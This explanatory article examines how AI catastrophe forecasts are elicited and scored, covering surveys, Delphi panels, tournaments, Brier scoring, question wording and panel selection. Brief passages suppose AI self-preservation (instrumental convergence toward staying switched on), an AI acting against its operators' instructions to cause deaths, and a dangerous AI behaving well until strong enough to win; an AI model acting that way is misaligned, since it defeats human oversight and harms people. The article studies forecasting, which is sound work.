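# AI risk forecasts built for consensus and forecasts built for accuracy

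## What are AI risk forecasts, and what are they collected for?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a serious harm within a given period. The harms range from a fatal power grid failure to the death of a large part of humanity. The worst of them have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers ask people for their judgments, usually as probabilities. This is called expert elicitation, a term for any structured procedure for collecting judgments from a chosen group of people, known as the panel. Morgan points out in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that a probability obtained this way reflects what one person believes based on the evidence that person has.

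Published forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean estimate of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, from a panel that answered in late 2025. Its threshold for catastrophe was far lower, at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The figures concern different events and come from different people answering under different procedures, and the researchers collected them for different purposes.

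### Three ways of asking

In an expert survey, each person answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey at the time, conducted in the fall of 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

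A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which panelists see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts.

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on defined events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known series, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Five research programs competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put its best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. These superforecasters now take part in many studies of AI risk, often alongside domain experts, whom organizers choose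 for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. The main tournament on AI and other threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

People collect AI risk forecasts for at least four purposes: to predict accurately, to understand a disagreement, to give decision-makers a result they will accept as authoritative, and to gather people behind a position. Each purpose has its own test of success, and only the test for prediction produces a numerical score.

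### Prediction, and how to score it

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days will be wet. A good scoring method should also give better scores to forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones.

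Weather forecasters were arguing about how to judge forecasts long before anyone forecast AI. They had been at it for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on how to measure a forecast's quality, when Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score, in its common form, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the outcome *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, a forecast *p* scores (*p* − *x*)². A forecaster's record is the average score over all questions, and lower is better.

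Squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Someone who believes a risk is 10% would expect the best score from reporting zero, so this score would encourage people to understate the risk of rare disasters.

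Three hypothetical forecasters give one such disaster probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The last column of the table gives the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
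| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |

If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the first gets the better Brier score (squared error) by 0.0099. But if the true chance was 10%, the disaster would still fail to happen nine times in ten, and each time the less accurate forecast would score better. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence about which forecast is right. It is only 1.1 times as likely if the true chance is 1% as if it is 10% (0.99 against 0.90), so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would move to about 52% in favor of the lower figure. If the true chance were 10% on each of a set of comparable, independent questions, it would take 29 of them for the probability of seeing no disasters to fall below 5%. Human extinction offers only one history to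 observe, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

The choice of score depends on what one cares about. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance from one who gave it 0.01%, while the logarithmic score penalizes the second twice as heavily. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept in *False Dichotomy Alert* that a program aimed at extreme risks would need different metrics, including the logarithmic score. They also note that the sponsors of the superforecasting project wanted quick feedback, so they chose questions about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors', which is strong evidence of skill on that kind of question. Tetlock and his coauthors expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero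 as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows at what point it disappears.

Slow feedback makes this worse. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that it makes ordinary tournaments poorly suited to producing useful forecasts about existential risk, and propose rewarding forecasters partly for predicting each other's judgments. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes when the organizers reviewed its accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Morgan raises the more basic concern that people who know a great deal about a subject may not be able to predict it, especially where individual and social behavior decides the outcome. This concern is relevant to AI because much of the danger depends on what companies and governments do.

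A forecast can't be scored without resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and a forecaster who seems to be wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or is merely late. Resolution criteria rule out these excuses, but they sometimes produce odd results. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On June 12, days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that the order did not count because both models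 had already been released. That ruling might seem unfair to a reader who wanted to know whether governments would step in, but not to a forecaster who had answered the question as written.

### Dialogue, authority and coalitions

Some researchers collect probabilities mainly to find out why people disagree. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it near zero. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines the reasons for such disagreement. Its main finding is that many AI experts, however skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This may explain the disagreement, but a single survey cannot show whether unfamiliarity lowers concern or whether unconcerned people see no reason to read the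 arguments. The finding would be useful even if every number in the survey turned out to be wrong.

Success here means that the two sides can say where they disagree and, ideally, what observation would change either side's mind, even if they don't converge. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues would go further and have rival camps make "reputational bets", in which each side commits in advance to what it expects an experiment or a series of events to show, and to adjusting its confidence if it loses. This is a form of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute, and it uses the scoring of forecasts to advance the debate.

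A minister or regulator also needs an answer that can support a decision in public. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied when such people take up scientific advice. They argue that several audiences must find the advice sufficiently salient (it bears on a choice the user actually faces), credible (it meets scientific standards) and legitimate (the process was fair and considered the views of those affected), all at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific standing, but the governments it was written for largely ignored it because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries challenged its reports because so few of their scientists had taken part. Improving one quality can also weaken another. For example, involving officials makes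 the questions more relevant but can make the science look political.

The evidence for this comes from case studies of groundwater in the American plains, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries, rather than from an experiment. Still, later papers have built on the framework. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that grew out of the work, restates the claim for science and technology in general, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* adapts it to expert committees in public health.

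To be legitimate in the everyday sense, meaning that decision-makers accept it as authoritative, a result needs all three qualities. Seeking that acceptance also gives organizers a respectable reason to want agreement. Cash and colleagues observe that opponents of an assessment play up any disagreement among the experts to discredit it. Users who cannot judge the science themselves go by who took part and how the work was done. Over time they can also check whether the scientists were right, but for forecasts about the coming decades that check comes too late to help, so they have to rely mostly on the participants and the procedure.

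Building a coalition doesn't require a forecast, though coalition-builders often use one. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, the heads of leading AI companies and other public figures signed a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The sentence contains no probability or date, and no event could prove it wrong. It is useful for building a coalition because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it. Its success depends on who signs it and what others then do. For instance, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) quotes the sentence, and names Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the signatories, to argue that AI companies must assess catastrophic risks.

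### Telling the purpose from the design

Few forecasting exercises have a single purpose, and a stated aim can mislead, as the 2022 tournament shows. Its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised accurate forecasts and informative explanations, and offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. The organizers later said they had wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions went with particular views about the long term. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a widely read commentary, took the goal to be consensus estimates of the danger, and reported that the forecasters had failed to converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, confirm that four months of discussion moved neither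 side much. That is a failure if the tournament was meant to produce consensus, but a finding if it was meant to test persuasion.

Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method "builds consensus" and also that it brings out genuine disagreement. They say they aim to help decision-makers set priorities. In a footnote, they say that the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. This fits the study's design, in which nobody will score the panelists, panelists see their peers' ratings and reasons between rounds, and many of them are coauthors of the published study. This design adds more to the result's authority than to its accuracy, however good the individual estimates are.

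A forecast's purpose can affect it at six steps: wording, panel, feedback, reward, summary and citation. Organizers who plan to score forecasts must write questions that an outsider could resolve, while those who want people to sign a statement do better with wording that allows several readings. In choosing panelists, a track record matters most for prediction, while a range of countries and disciplines matters most for authority. Morgan, who wants to capture the range of responsible opinion, says the organizer must include every major school of thought but doesn't need a representative sample.

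Feedback between panelists may help them learn, or may only make their forecasts more alike. There is experimental evidence of learning on short-term geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, and those in teams or markets did roughly 10% better than those who worked alone. Some panels offer no reward, some pay for accuracy, and some give credit for persuading others.

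The organizers then have to summarize the judgments. Morgan thinks it is generally better to show their spread than to combine them, since experts with different models of the world can produce an average that none of them holds. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of flame retardants, notes that elicitation often reveals a wider range of opinion than consensus documents report. Citation is the only step the organizers don't control, because whoever quotes the figure decides whether to include the definition, the time limit and the dissenting views.

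A Delphi study and a tournament usually differ in most of these steps. When their numbers disagree, readers cannot tell from the comparison alone which step is responsible.

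## How much does the wording of the question change the number?

The best evidence on wording comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run the survey four times since 2016. The 2023 figures are the latest available, since *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 guide to the survey's methods, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

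Grace's team invited about 20,000 published AI researchers to take the survey, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. At each stage, the team randomly assigned respondents to one topic or one version of a question, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample.

In a split-sample design, chance alone decides who sees which version of the question, so the groups should hold much the same views on average, and a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Comparing separate surveys cannot isolate the effect of wording in this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, but each also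 drew its own sample, so wording is only one possible reason for the spread.

### Four versions of the extinction question

In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half gave the probability that future AI advances would cause this. A quarter answered the same question with a 100-year limit. The remaining quarter gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause it. In a separate question, nearly everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of very capable AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

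| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, as one of five outcomes adding to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

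Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. In 2023 the two means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail can make a story easier to imagine and so seem more likely, even though it cannot make the story more probable.

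The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the two groups. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half the group answers 10% or more. The share who did was 47% in one group and 51% in the other. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair if the aim is to learn whether AI researchers put the risk nearer to 5% or to 0.05%.

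The lower mean for the question with five outcomes, 9% against 14% to 19% for the other versions, is harder to explain. If anything, it should be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the very capable AI would exist. Making five numbers add to 100% may restrain the highest answers, because any probability added to disaster has to come from another outcome. But the wording changed along with the format, so their effects cannot be separated in this survey.

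Some wording changes have no detectable effect. Grace and colleagues found none when they asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and showed half the respondents one extra example of such research, on bias in AI models.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's clearest framing effect is on timing. Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of reaching that point by each date. The other half saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until the chance of having reached it would be that high. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, which rises toward 100% over time, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2050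 should reveal that belief in either format.

Respondents who were given dates put the 50% point 34 years away, at about 2057, and those who were given probabilities put it 17 years away, at about 2040. The gap ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research on which format is more accurate, and the 2023 team did not know either. They weighted the two equally, which produced the published forecast of a 50% chance by 2047.

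Respondents may take the numbers in a question as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like, so a list ending 50 years out could make a long wait seem normal. The survey did not test this guess. It would matter for risk estimates, because a question such as "how likely is this by 2030?" uses the fixed-date format that made researchers predict a later arrival for machine intelligence.

### What counts as the event

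Grace's team also asked a different set of respondents to forecast the full automation of labor, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence, although the two should come at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ. Respondents considered four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they reached the question about all occupations. Only the group asked about high-level machine intelligence was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when the technology would be adopted, although the instructions told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

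The extinction question is hard to interpret because of the phrase after "or". Grace explains that her team wanted to include futures that would in effect be the end of humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

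No survey has split its sample between these two readings, but the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives an idea of how much severity matters. Its participants forecast two levels of disaster from all causes by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' figure for extinction was therefore about a third of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a ninth.

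Whether superforecasters are less worried about AI than experts depends on the harm in question, and for milder harms they can be more worried. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026 about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

Organizers can vary a question's wording to understand a disagreement. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people skeptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. It also gave them a wider definition of a bad outcome, which included population decline and very low self-reported well-being. If two camps are far apart on extinction but close on the wider definition, part of their disagreement is about how bad things will get rather than whether they will go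 wrong.

### The deadline and the assumed world

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question left the median at 5%. The mean fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell by six points, which is probably too much to be chance. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within this century, which fits their expectation of high-level machine intelligence by about 2047, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

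Shorter deadlines must matter more, but converting a forecast from one deadline to another requires assuming how the risk is spread over time. If it were spread evenly, which few people who worry about AI believe, a 5% risk over a century would be a risk of about 0.26% in any five years.

Many estimates also depend on what governments and companies do in the meantime. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), cites two researchers' personal estimates in a note. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

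It is tempting to conclude that Williams is the more pessimistic, but the second figure covers only some of the possible futures. The overall risk is

*P* = *s* × 70% + (1 − *s*) × *r*,

where *s* is the chance that governments and companies do nothing, and *r* is the risk if they act. Someone who thinks both courses equally likely, and puts the risk at 10% if they act, has an overall estimate of 40%. Williams's own values for *s* and *r* are not part of the reported statement.

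Conditions of this kind are useful when the organizers state them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of faster AI progress under several hypothetical scenarios (METR, 2025). In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 was about twelve times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, though the scenarios in both studies were about technology.

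The evidence that adding an assumption about policy changes the number is much weaker. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, with the added condition that AI development goes ahead "unimpeded". Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, was surveyed more than two years later, and picked ranges such as 40–60%, whereas the AI researchers typed in a number. The paper lists these differences and the added condition as likely reasons for the gap, but the study design doesn't show how much each contributed.

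### Percentages, odds and very small risks

By far the largest reported effect of format comes from a survey of college graduates that the organizers of the 2022 tournament ran alongside it. When the graduates answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they first read the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

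If anything like this happens with AI researchers, their 5% median is weak evidence of what they believe, but Grace doubts that it happens. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave far higher numbers, which cannot all be failed attempts to write a tiny one. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not, although the first group had presumably seen more examples of unlikely disasters.

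Her argument about whole numbers works against the idea that people round badly. It works less well against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until asked, then pick one from whatever scale they see. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 feels low, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 feels far too high to someone who has just read about lightning. The comparison between researchers also has a weakness, since people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

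The survey also changed two things at once, the format and the examples. In an online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers suggested separating the effects of the two by giving one group percentages with examples of very rare events, and another group odds with examples of common ones, such as a coin landing tails. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would transform the estimates.

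The direction of the difference fits research on how people read risks. Readers generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). If odds sound scarier, a person who wants to express mild concern will give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. But a difference in tone can hardly explain a factor of 750,000, so the examples probably caused much of the gap. Even an experiment that varied only the format couldn't show which format produces more accurate answers, because the true risk of extinction is unknown. An experiment on rare events with known frequencies, such as lightning strikes, could test that, though people may reason differently about AI.

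### How the purpose gets into the wording

AI Impacts wanted the opinions of a whole research field. A page of definitions before each question would have driven away respondents, so it used short questions with broad terms that respondents interpreted for themselves. "Severe disempowerment" might mean rule by a few companies to one person and mass enslavement to another. The 5% median therefore combines estimates of somewhat different events. Broad wording does let researchers who would never agree on a definition take part in the same survey. The 272-expert Delphi study addressed the differing interpretations by giving its panel a severity scale.

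A question meant for scoring needs an answer that somebody can declare, and this requirement can change what the number means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the institute's long-running expert panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. To make this vague outcome scorable, the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, despite having no uncertainty about the result. The predicted share equals a probability only if the panel would be unanimous however events turned out. After readers objected, the institute changed its description of the result.

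Karger and colleagues call the general problem a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and a worked example shows how it arises. The broad question concerns the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A scorable version, with a lower threshold like the one in the institute's 2026 question, might read:

> What is the probability that, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2035, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions causes at least 1,000 deaths in a single event? The answer is yes if, by the end of 2036, at least three of five judges whom the organizers name in advance conclude that the deaths would not have happened without the system's action.

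Two forecasters who give different answers to this question now disagree about the same event, and by 2037 one of them will have a better score. But the question no longer counts a future in which people gradually lose control of their governments without mass deaths, an engineered pandemic in which the AI did exactly what a terrorist wanted, or anything that happens after 2035. Forecasters also have to predict what five judges will conclude, which may depend on politics and on how much evidence survives.

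The answer can still inform the broad question, but only through a further judgment about how the two are related, which no scoring rule can settle. Suppose a forecaster puts the broad risk at 5% and thinks the 1,000-death event would happen by 2035 in 60% of the futures that end in disaster and in 10% of the others. If the event occurs, Bayes' rule raises the estimate of the broad risk from 5% to 24%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 2.3%. Another forecaster, who expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, might put both percentages at 10%, and then neither result would change their estimate of the broad risk.

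With a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, the median forecaster already expects the event by 2050, so its occurrence would barely distinguish people who fear extinction from people who don't. An event that killed a hundred million people would distinguish them sharply, but a question with that threshold would almost certainly close without the event having happened.

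## How much do the choice of panel and the way answers are combined change the number?

After wording a question, the organizers still have to choose who answers it and how to combine the answers into one number. Anyone with the raw answers can easily measure the effect of the combining method by trying several. The effect of the panel is much harder to isolate, because nobody can randomly assign people to be AI researchers or superforecasters, and two panels rarely answer the same question at the same time under the same rules.

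### Routes onto a panel

Many surveys use lists of publications to choose whom to invite. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six AI venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 92% of them. This method gives organizers little room to favor people they agree with, but it leaves out engineers who don't publish and people who study AI through economics or law. It also selects for skill at machine learning, which may not help people predict how AI will affect society.

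Organizers who invite people by name can fill those gaps, but their own idea of who matters then shapes the panel. Some also ask panelists to recommend others, which reaches people who aren't on any list. But if panelists recommend colleagues who think as they do, the panel's existing views get more weight.

An open call for volunteers, such as the one for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, attracts people who already care about the subject. Choosing people by their forecasting record guards against this, because superforecasters earned their title on other topics. But most of them qualified on geopolitical questions with quick feedback, where expecting little change is often right. That habit may make them less accurate about a technology that is changing fast.

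### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to take part do not respond, however they are recruited. The AI Impacts team reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. In principle, the 85% who did not respond could overturn any result. Of the respondents who answered the broad question about human extinction or severe disempowerment, 47% put the probability at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share would be 7% if none of the nonrespondents held this view and 92% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but a large sample does not rule them out.

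Grace and colleagues tried to reduce the problem before they measured it. They offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each 5% of the addresses. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people with no special interest in the topic. The researchers also kept the description of the survey vague to attract such people, but the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series, which had received a lot of publicity.

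They then looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts, but respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. If the lower response rate in Asia had any effect, it probably reduced the overall figure slightly.

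A more worrying possibility is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the sample. Respondents who had thought about the extinction question a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Reweighting these two groups could not bring their combined median below 5%.

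This is reassuring only if the researchers who didn't respond think like respondents with similar backgrounds and levels of interest. Comparing careers would not reveal whether people deleted the email because they found the subject silly or an earlier survey in the series alarmist. Grace and colleagues accurately report finding no evidence of strong participation bias, but their tests could have missed it.

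### An audience that chose the subject

People who sought out the subject gave much higher numbers than AI researchers did. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he coauthored. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the event, surveyed the audience and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, about half worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, their median answer to the adapted AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

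The gap may reflect the added "unimpeded" condition, the later date and the answer format as well as the panel. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle and the label "roughly a coin flip". A researcher who would have typed 5% had to pick the 5–20% range, which the study counts as 12.5%. That conversion cannot explain a median of 50%, but an uncertain person may well be drawn to the middle option. The setting also differed, since the audience was waiting in a hall to hear the case for extinction.

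Another question from the same event gives better evidence about the panel. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience whether they agreed with the 2023 one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% did. Other pollsters had used exactly the same sentence and found agreement of 70% among 1,001 US voters in July 2023 and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, so wording cannot explain the differences. Growing concern over time could explain some of the audience's high figure, but not why undergraduates in 2024 agreed less than voters had in 2023. Asking different people can apparently change the level of agreement by tens of percentage points, even within one university.

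The audience's mean estimate rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, after Soares's talk and the discussion. That change was much smaller than the 34-point gap between this audience and the AI researchers before the event. Some of the rise may be politeness, since people had just listened to a speaker who hoped they would raise their estimates.

### Does knowing the arguments count as expertise?

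A panel of "AI experts" can include many AI safety researchers or almost none, and safety researchers see the risk very differently from other experts. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program in Cambridge that also funded the study. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

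Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

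Field's survey included an experiment relevant to whether ignorance causes the skepticism. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but he could not show that the warnings had any effect. At Harvard, by contrast, 60% of the people who had heard little about the arguments raised their estimates after the event, and none lowered them. The Harvard study had no control group, and its newcomers had chosen to attend. Field's respondents read for less than five minutes, and only 87 of them reached the last third of the survey. Neither result settles whether skeptical researchers would become worried if they studied the subject properly.

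Organizers therefore have to use their own judgment about how many safety researchers to include, because the data cannot settle the question. Knowing the safety literature is probably a form of expertise to some extent, so a panel without safety researchers would lack relevant knowledge. But people probably also study that literature partly because they are already worried, so a panel full of them would overstate how worried the field is.

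### LEAP, a panel built by several routes

The Forecasting Research Institute faced the same problem when it set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited AI authors, prominent economists, contributors to leading AI models, staff of policy institutes and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Those invited recommended 172 more.

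Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 were AI policy specialists, 76 were computer scientists, 76 came from industry and 68 were economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, out of 67 invited, and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had taken part diligently in the institute's earlier research. LEAP's organizers weight the public's answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, education and party.

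Of the 4,013 experts on the organizers' full list, 280 (7%) took part. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity, compared with 14% of people on the original invitation list. Employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those originally invited.

The organizers correct for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They repeatedly adjust each person's weight until the weighted panel matches the invitation list on all the chosen characteristics at once. If ties to Effective Altruism were the only mismatch, each panelist with such ties would get a weight of 0.5 and each of the others about 1.2. Reweighting did not change the main conclusions.

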